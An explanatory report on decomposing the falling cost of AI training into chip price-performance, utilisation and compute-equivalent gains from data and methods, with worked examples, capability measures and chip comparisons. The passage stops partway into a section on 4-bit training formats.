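# How better chips, faster kernels and cleaner data combine to cut the cost of training AI models, and how to measure each one's share

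## How a training run's cost breaks down into factors

Developers train a large language model, a program that predicts text, by running an enormous quantity of text through it on specialised chips and adjusting it after each batch to improve its predictions. The cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar, and better software keeps them busier. Developers remove duplicates and junk from the training text, and researchers find better model designs and training methods. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in February 2026 and concluded that improvements in data and methods alone reduce the arithmetic needed for a given ability severalfold each year, with very wide error bars. Gains from chips and the software that drives them come on top of that.

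Better chips, faster kernels and cleaner data all reduce the same total cost, and the usual measures of progress capture only some of them, so it is hard to work out how much each one saves.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Developers publish little about how much computing reinforcement learning takes, so most measurements of falling costs cover pretraining.

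The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, regardless of which chips ran or for how long. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

A short rule links training compute to the size of the model and the amount of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from that token takes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D tokens, then:

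training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built Chinchilla to test their theory of how to spend a compute budget, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb. The rule is only approximate. For Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. Among other things, the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another across the context, the stretch of text the model can consult at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it was small for their models, whose contexts ran to about a thousand tokens, but it may not be small for very long contexts.

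Frontier models now use at least a hundred times as much. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including later training stages.

### From loss to compute-equivalent gain

Comparing the cost of two models at the same ability requires a measure of ability. The choice of measure matters a good deal, and the next section discusses it. The simplest candidate is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It measures how poorly a model predicts each token, on average, in text held back from training, so lower is better. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and developers use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

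The numbers move in small steps. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code, and values below 0.8 for its recent models. A scaling law, a fitted formula that links loss to training compute, shows how much computing such steps are worth. In its simple form, with C for training compute:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

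The loss has a floor because even a perfect model could not predict text completely. The floor varies with the text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtract a floor of 1.9 in their experiments on web text, well above the losses that OpenAI reports on code. OpenAI does not know the floor for its own code. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the loss above the floor the reducible loss. It shrinks by a fixed proportion each time compute grows by a given factor.

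The formula is accurate enough for developers to plan around. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted such a formula to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to forecast the model's final loss accurately.

Hoffmann and colleagues split the reducible part in two, with one term that falls as parameters grow and another that falls as tokens grow:

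loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. This version is used to decide how to divide a fixed budget of 6 × N × D between a bigger model and more text. As compute increases, the recommendation is to grow both at the same rate, whereas earlier practice had put most of the extra compute into model size. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and beat it across a wide range of tests.

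Two models can be trained with the same number of FLOP and differ in ability. To express that difference as a saving, we can use the scaling law to calculate how much compute the weaker model would have needed to match the stronger one's loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor on the loss and found an exponent b of about 0.05, at which doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. If a cleaner dataset lowers the loss by 5% with compute unchanged, matching that with the old dataset would take (1/0.95)^(1/0.05), or about 2.8 times the compute. The exact figure depends on the fitted exponent and the floor, but a modest drop in loss is generally equivalent to a large multiple of compute.

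The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the multiple of training compute that would raise a model's score as much as the improvement does. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe how to estimate it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A model trained with compute C is tested with and without the improvement. C′ is the estimated compute at which the unimproved method would reach the improved score, and the gain is C′/C. They devised the measure for techniques applied after pretraining. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to call a calculator and a search system, outscored GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. Davidson and colleagues warn against reading this as a general 20-fold improvement, since a calculator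 helps with little besides arithmetic.

Gundlach and colleagues write the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C. One number describes the improvement at every scale if f is constant, but if f varies, the number is meaningful only alongside the amount of compute at which it was measured.

This factor includes both better data and better methods. Researchers usually call the fall in compute per capability "algorithmic progress", and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page includes algorithms, data quality and training techniques under that term. Ho thinks the term is a misnomer because it covers more than algorithms.

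Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If a run uses 10²⁴ FLOP and its methods give a 3× gain, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this idea to combine two trends. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 25-fold. They multiplied the two to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, but called this more speculative than the rest of their paper because a gain on one image task may not carry over to other tasks.

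Effective compute is a relative measure, so *four times the effective compute of GPT-4* has no meaning until someone names the test on which the two models are to match, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that it reduces all progress to one dimension. Methods may get better at reproducing old capabilities faster than they get better at reaching new ones, and a single multiplier hides the difference. For example, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes an existing ability much cheaper to copy. But Ho notes that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not help the next run of that size produce a more capable model. Analysts also tend to leave out the cost of training the stronger model, which overstates the saving.

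### The cost identity

A developer rents or buys accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processors (GPUs). Each has a peak speed in FLOP per second at a stated number precision, since a chip works faster on less precise numbers. Price-performance is the peak speed that a dollar buys. Multiplying it by the time that dollar pays for gives peak FLOP per dollar. For example, if a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second rents for $2 an hour (round numbers chosen for illustration), a dollar pays for 1,800 seconds, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak.

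No training run reaches the peak. Chips spend part of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Model FLOP utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into arithmetic the model needs. At 36%, the dollar yields about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of actual training compute. What that compute is worth depends on the data and methods, so the last factor is the compute-equivalent gain:

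effective compute = dollars × peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation × compute-equivalent gain

This equation holds by definition, but we need evidence to determine the size of each factor and whether one can change without affecting the others. For a fixed capability, the left-hand side is constant, so the dollar cost falls by the same factor by which the product of the other three terms rises.

Forecasters have long treated some of these terms separately. An interactive model by Epoch AI has separate inputs for investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown split the growth of compute into cheaper hardware and bigger budgets spread over more chips. Neither lists utilisation separately, though it is a distinct factor that different people work on, often by rewriting kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip.

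Most improvements have an obvious place in the identity. The table also shows whether each one changes the FLOP, the hours on unchanged chips, or the dollars needed to reach a fixed capability.

| Improvement | Factor it enters | FLOP | Hours, same chips | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip with more speed for the price | Peak FLOP per dollar | No | No | Yes |
| Lower rent for the same chip | Peak FLOP per dollar | No | No | Yes |
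| Coarser numbers on the same chip | Peak FLOP per dollar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faster kernels | Utilisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deduplicated, filtered text | Compute-equivalent gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better model design or training method | Compute-equivalent gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some choices affect two factors. Hoffmann and colleagues made their models slightly shallower than published research on model shape recommended, because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. They were willing to give up a little compute-equivalent gain for better utilisation.

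The formula leaves out the run's length and electricity use, but either can replace dollars. If the formula starts with chip-hours, the next term becomes peak FLOP per chip-hour; if it starts with kilowatt-hours, that term becomes peak FLOP per kilowatt-hour. Utilisation and the compute-equivalent gain do not change. Multiplying a gain in energy efficiency by a gain in FLOP per dollar would be a mistake, because they use different denominators for the same run and the cost of a chip-hour already includes electricity.

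Calendar time needs more care than chip-hours. Using twice as many chips for half as long takes the same number of chip-hours, and costs roughly the same if utilisation stays the same. But adding chips cannot keep shortening the run indefinitely, because some training steps have to happen in sequence. *GATE* lists this restriction among the things effective compute ignores.

### Sharing out a product

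Suppose a developer moves to chips with twice the FLOP per dollar, raises utilisation from 36% to 45% (a 1.25× improvement), and cleans the training text well enough to reach the same capability with half the compute. Together, the three changes cut the cost by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 2 = 5. At the illustrative prices above, matching the capability of a Chinchilla-size run would cost about $181,000 instead of about $907,000.

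The chips' share of the $726,000 saving depends on the order in which the changes are applied. In the order just given, the chips save $454,000, utilisation $91,000 and the data $181,000, so the chips seem to deserve more than 60% of the credit and the data a quarter. If the data comes first and the chips last, their two figures swap, even though the chips and the data each halve the remaining cost in either order. Whichever is applied first saves more because the remaining cost is larger at that point.

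Logarithms remove the problem because they turn a product into a sum, in which each factor's contribution is the same in any order. In base 2, which counts doublings, a fivefold gain is 2.32 doublings. The chips contributed 1, the data 1 and utilisation 0.32, so their shares are 43%, 43% and 14%. Any other base gives the same shares. Equal factors get equal shares, and a factor of 1, which changes nothing, gets zero.

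A factor with a small log share can still cut costs substantially. Gundlach and colleagues break down a 3,360× gain from better training methods, measured at 2023 levels of compute against the LSTM, an older design for language models. They trace 352× to the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all current models use, and 3.7× to the rebalancing of parameters and text that Chinchilla made standard. Together, those two changes make up 88% of the gain in logarithms. The remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.6, which would still cut the cost of training by more than half.

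The method assumes that the size of each factor does not depend on the others. When this assumption fails, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are changed, even when the shares are calculated in logarithms. Analysts then use methods such as the Shapley decomposition, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order.

### FLOP, hours and dollars

The gain measured for the developer in the example depends on the method. Counting FLOP gives 2×, all of it from the data. Timing the old and new recipes on the old chips gives 2.5×, from data and kernels together. Comparing invoices gives 5×. All three figures are correct. They differ because each covers a different set of factors, so they are not rival estimates of "progress".

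A FLOP count is the cleanest of these measures and the narrowest. It doesn't change when chips get cheaper or kernels get faster. Hernandez and Brown note that their figures exclude gains from low-precision arithmetic, better kernels and higher utilisation. They also count only the final run, not the experiments that led up to it.

Chip time captures more factors than a FLOP count, but the type of chip has to be specified. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites an analysis of leaked data by the research organisation SemiAnalysis. The analysis suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or some 2.3 to 2.5 million chip-days. The article also quotes an estimate that the newer H100 is about three times as good as the A100. On H100s, the same training would take roughly 0.8 million chip-days,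 with the same number of FLOPs.

Holding the chips fixed removes the effect of better chips but doesn't separate the other factors. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. Between May 2024 and mid-2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup over 82 recorded steps, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. That averages 4.4% a step. The total doesn't show how much of the speedup came from faster kernels and how much from better training methods, because both reduce the same measured time.

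The dollar cost of a training run also reflects factors that have little to do with technology. Hernandez and Brown report that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, fell 10-fold. The price of training a model to the same accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in a public contest called DawnBench. They say the price reflects better algorithms, better chips, higher utilisation, and cheaper cloud rental through competition.

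The 184-fold fall in price cannot be split into 10-fold from fewer FLOP and 18-fold from chips, rent and utilisation, because the price and FLOP figures cover different periods. The FLOP figure compares designs published four years apart, while the price fell in less than a year, through contest entries that may not have used the later design. A proper split would need the FLOP, chip-hours and price of the same two runs.

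## What counts as the same capability

Before saying that a capability has become ten times cheaper, an analyst has to decide when an old model and a new one are equally capable. Analysts usually match them on pretraining loss, on their score in a single test, or on an index that combines many tests. These measures can give very different results. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart, and their losses are almost the same, but their index scores differ by about 20 points, as large a gap as the one between GPT-5 and a leading model from the year before.

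### Loss on held-out text

To calculate loss, take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all T tokens of the test text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's code is about 0.99, which gives a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4's loss is about 0.91, which gives 40%.

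Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these losses in November 2026 alongside descriptions of what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working step by step. OpenAI got groundbreaking results when it began giving open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects more new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he concedes that nobody could have been sure in advance where the earlier ones would appear. Two models with the same loss predict the text equally well, but nobody can tell from the loss what either model can do.

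OpenAI tests on its own code because the code is unpublished. *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's reasoning in its notes, which is that a model that merely memorises better will look smarter if the test text is too similar to the training text. But Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given what they had trained on, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

Loss figures from different companies usually can't be compared. Pachocki points to their different test sets and training mixtures. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, adds the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a file of 1,000 bytes, for a total surprise of 200. If one tokeniser cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model's loss is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00, though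 neither predicts the file better. Suleyman suggests using bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = total surprise / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models in the example score 0.29.

Microsoft could skip this conversion for its own model, MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft run it on OpenAI's test set. The result was 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for OpenAI's own models may not all be comparable, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. If the newer tokeniser cuts code into longer pieces, the uncorrected chart would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

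### Small steps near the floor

Pachocki also lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss. As models approach it, progress on the chart will slow, while each remaining step stands for a larger improvement. The scaling law shows why. Rearranging loss = floor + a × C^(−b) gives the extra compute that unchanged methods would need to get from a loss L₁ to a lower loss L₂:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − floor) / (L₂ − floor))^(1/b)

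The required compute depends on how much of the remaining distance to the floor the step covers. With a floor of 0.6 and an exponent b of 0.15, both chosen only for illustration, the same fall of 0.01 is worth very different amounts:

| Fall in loss | Distance from the floor | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.38 | 1.2× |
| 0.80 to 0.79 | 0.20 to 0.19 | 1.4× |
| 0.70 to 0.69 | 0.10 to 0.09 | 2.0× |
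| 0.65 to 0.64 | 0.05 to 0.04 | 4.4× |

So a flattening loss curve is weak evidence that progress has slowed, and outsiders can't convert OpenAI's record into compute with any confidence. With the same exponent, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 10× the compute if the floor is 0.4, 82× if it is 0.6 and more than 4,000× if it is 0.7.

That range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty because it assumes a fixed exponent. Fitting the formula to real runs with a lower assumed floor generally gives a smaller exponent, which brings the compute multiple back up. With no floor and the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the fall in loss is equivalent to a 37-fold increase in compute. But fitting the floor and exponent together requires the loss and compute of many comparable runs, and OpenAI has published only the losses.

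### From one benchmark to an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers. It measures something people want from a model, and its scores reflect skills learned after pretraining. But each benchmark can distinguish models only over a limited range of ability. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. In the same data, a version of GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, so neither score alone is enough to judge how capable the model is.

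Equal benchmark scores are not evidence of equal ability when the test is far too hard or far too easy for both models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do so well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, that their scores would barely differ.

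Their solution is to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C_m (not to be confused with compute), and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions.

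The curve accounts for saturation. For example, the original fit puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On WinoGrande, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it predicts 12% and 90%. The capability gap is the same, but the second benchmark is in the right range to show it.

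Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Because some models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark. The scores alone don't fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty and slope.

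The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark results. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can slightly shift an old model's score. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) replaced the original least-squares fit with a method that gives better-justified error ranges.

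Ho and colleagues deliberately simplify ability to one number, though they accept that it isn't one. Their formula explains, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but some of its errors suggest that models have different strengths. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On a test that involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four numbers instead, including one for scientific knowledge and one for working as an agent. Four numbers are harder to estimate from the available data than one, because only 6% of the paper's grid of test-takers and benchmarks contains a score. The method therefore needs extra assumptions, such as that successive models in a family tend to improve.

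### Where loss and the index disagree

Pachocki concedes that loss does not account for chain-of-thought reasoning. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a comparison that shows how much loss omits. The table gives the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them. It also gives the public scores and error ranges from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

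| Model | Released | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. This added about 15 to 20 points to their index scores and left the loss almost unchanged. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, predicts text better than o3 but scores well below it. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140, with barely any difference in loss.

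The two indices aren't interchangeable because, according to a profile titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's relies mostly on internal benchmarks that overlap little with the public ones. But the four models rank in the same order on both, and the public error ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise.

The disagreement is larger over a longer period. thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, but Epoch AI scores them at 125.8 and 152.0. Loss alone would suggest that OpenAI made very little progress between the two models.

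Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the index's rise is not explained by lower loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's index score from its release date and its base model's tokeniser-adjusted loss. At a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improve by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (35% to 75%) would continue even if loss did not change. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to the leading closed models, and 19 models is a small sample. But the result is in the same direction as Kaplan's comparison, and it comes from models whose losses outsiders can measure.

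The index doesn't include the cost of running a model. Reasoning models use more computing power per answer, and Epoch AI often tests them at a high reasoning setting. A model can therefore match an older one's score after less training but cost more to run.

### How the yardstick changes each cause's share

A cheaper chip or a faster kernel that does the same arithmetic produces the same model, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its savings are therefore the same whether the analyst measures capability by loss or by any other score. Lower-precision arithmetic is an exception because rounding can make a model slightly worse, and a fair comparison has to count that drop in quality against the gain in speed.

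An analysis can still understate the contribution of chips and kernels. They also make reinforcement learning cheaper, and developers can spend the saving on more of it. An analyst who matches models on the index but counts only pretraining FLOP will then credit better methods with an improvement that came from extra computing in reinforcement learning.

The yardstick matters most for data. A model that had learned its training text perfectly would still predict a different kind of text less well than a model trained on that kind. Its lowest possible loss would be

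lowest loss = floor of the test text + mismatch between training and test text

Statisticians call the mismatch term the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and more compute doesn't remove it. If a new dataset resembles the test text more closely, the loss falls even if the model is no more capable in general. The loss may even fall below the lowest value that the old dataset could reach with any amount of compute, in which case the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

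The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that something milder affects OpenAI's chart, because newer models train with more emphasis on code and the test consists of code. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, since measuring loss on web text, on code or on a miscellaneous mixture barely changed the estimate, and the losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly. But the results come from finished models whose developers wanted broad ability, so they are weaker evidence about experiments that deliberately remove a large part of the training text.

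Benchmarks can be biased in the other direction. Filtering towards educational text may raise scores on quiz-like tests more than it improves prediction in general, because the remaining text looks more like the quiz. An experimenter comparing the same two models may therefore find a much larger gain from cleaner data when reporting quiz scores than when reporting loss on ordinary web text. Averaging many tests into an index dilutes this bias but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, with some evidence that those who publish their weights do so more aggressively.

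## What better chips contribute

A new chip brings several improvements at once, which makes its saving harder to measure. Chips should otherwise be the easiest factor to measure, because their saving hardly depends on how an analyst defines capability. A new chip may do more arithmetic per second, per dollar or per watt, hold more data, read its memory faster, or exchange data faster with other chips. Only peak FLOP per dollar has its own term in the cost identity. Memory and the links between chips affect the cost through utilisation.

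### What limits a training run

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP but moves only 3n² numbers, because the chip reads two matrices and writes one. At two bytes per number, that is n/3 FLOP for every byte moved, or about 2,700 when n is 8,192. NVIDIA's H100, the chip buyers spent the most on in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis gives its memory bandwidth as 3.4 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it can do roughly 300 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte. The multiplication needs far more FLOP per byte than that, so it keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, and the chip's peak FLOP per second limits how fast it runs.

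Other steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, do only a few operations on each number. Memory bandwidth limits how fast these steps run, so a chip with twice the peak speed but the same bandwidth runs them no faster.

Memory size matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. A common training setup stores each parameter as a 16-bit working copy and a 32-bit master copy, plus a gradient (the direction in which to change the parameter) and two running averages, all in 32 bits. At 18 bytes per parameter, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, takes up 7.3 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 91 H100s before the run stores any intermediate results. Because the chips must exchange data at every step, the speed of the links between them also matters.

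Links between chips matter more when training on long texts. Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that Meta's utilisation fell from 41% to 38% when it lengthened the training sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, because each sequence then had to be spread over 16 servers. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, also put a heavy load on memory and links.

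Power matters mostly because it limits how many chips a site can run. A chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, draws 1.2 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling. That is a small part of the owner's full cost, which SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts at $1.86 an hour. But when a site's grid connection is fixed, FLOP per watt determines how large a training run it can host.

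### How fast chips improve

At a fixed precision of 16 bits, peak chip speed grows by 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The energy efficiency of leading chips grows at a similar rate, 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. This ratio rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Earlier Epoch AI estimates are lower. One estimated that leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated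 that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year. Because the 2023 to 2025 period is short and its growth was uneven, 30% to 40% seems a safer long-run rate than 49%.

The table compares recent chips at equal precision. Peak speeds are in PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and are dense figures, meaning they do not assume the chip can skip zeros. The numbers for NVIDIA's chips come mainly from NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis, and those for Google's TPUs from Tom's Hardware, i-SCOOP and *Google TPUs Series*. A dash marks a missing figure or a format the chip does not support.

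| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Fast links (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | – | 80 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 186 | 8 | 1.8 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 278 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | 3 |
| TPU Ironwood | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 192 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| TPU 8t | – | – | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 2.4 |

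The gain from one chip generation to the next depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip, is 1.6 times as fast as GB200 with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 times as fast with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. GB300 is faster than GB200 only in 4-bit arithmetic. It also draws more power (1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*), so it does less 16-bit work per watt than GB200.

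From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose almost ninefold, memory bandwidth less than sixfold and link speed only a little more than threefold. A training run that keeps an H100 busy may therefore leave a Rubin chip waiting for data. Google gave TPU 8t less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, apparently to save money.

Epoch AI's price-performance measure partly corrects for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, since it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But on this measure GB300 gets about a third more performance per dollar than GB200, and the extra must come from its 4-bit speed because the other speeds are identical, so a developer who trains in 8 bits won't see that gain.

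Profit margins also affect the comparison. Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's margin.

### Better chips and more chips

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown much faster than 49% a year, mostly because companies have bought more chips. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on chips rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold each quarter grew about 40-fold.

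On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of the growth and better chips for one quarter. Of the two, only better chips make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. The added spending pays for larger runs, more experiments and more users.

### Fewer bits per number

Chips also gain speed by using shorter numbers. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles peak speed, because the same wiring carries twice as many numbers at a time and shorter multiplications need less circuitry. Designers can change that ratio by giving more of the chip to one format. For example, Rubin's 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak.

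Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Many gradients are far smaller than 0.5, so they would all round to zero and the model would stop learning from them.

Block scaling deals with this by giving each small group of numbers a shared multiplier. If the largest number in a group is 0.03, the chip divides every number in the group by 0.005, so the largest becomes 6. A value of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2, and converts back to 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and still rounds to zero, so the method works best when the numbers in a group have similar sizes.

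MXFP4, an industry standard, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as multipliers. In the example, the multiplier would have to be 1/128, or about 0.0078. The largest number would then become 3.84, so the group would never use the value 6. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and finer multipliers, plus one 32-bit multiplier for the whole matrix. Its group multipliers bring storage to 4.5 bits per number.

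*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, adds several other repairs:

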